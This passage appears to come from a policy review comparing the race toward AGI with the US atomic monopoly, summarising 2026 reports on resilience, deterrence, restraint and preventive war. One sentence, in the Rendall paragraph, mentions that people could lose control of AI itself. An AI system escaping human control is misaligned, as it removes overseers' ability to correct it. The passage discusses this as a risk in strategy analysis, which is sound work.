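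*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) puts less emphasis on who reaches AGI first. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever military capabilities a rival gains from AI. The idea resembles Brodie's answer to the bomb, which was to make sure that a country could survive its enemy's strongest attack. It would also give the leading country less reason to strike first, because being overtaken would no longer look fatal.

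Rendall and colleagues add that people could lose control of AI itself, a danger the atomic monopoly did not pose. Racing leaves less time to make AI safe, and an attack that failed to stop a rival would probably make the rival race even less carefully. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with China, and think joint safety research could succeed even if broader agreements fail.

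These authors make little use of the 1945–53 debate over preventive war. Rendall and colleagues mention the Baruch Plan as a model for international control and the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that leaders will risk nuclear war. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. Fearon relies on the example of North Korea. Mueller's chapter relies on Japan in 1941 and refers generally to past attacks on nuclear programmes. Stokes has compared AGI with nuclear weapons as a technology that officials must learn about before making policy. The published summaries of his report and of Burdette and Demelash's paper do not mention the atomic monopoly.

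*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a problem that Truman's government never solved: how the United States could show its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage, in this case in AI, to threaten their existence. It suggests that even partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. A country leading in AGI would have to offer China more assurance than the Baruch Plan gave Stalin, and do so before its lead ran out.
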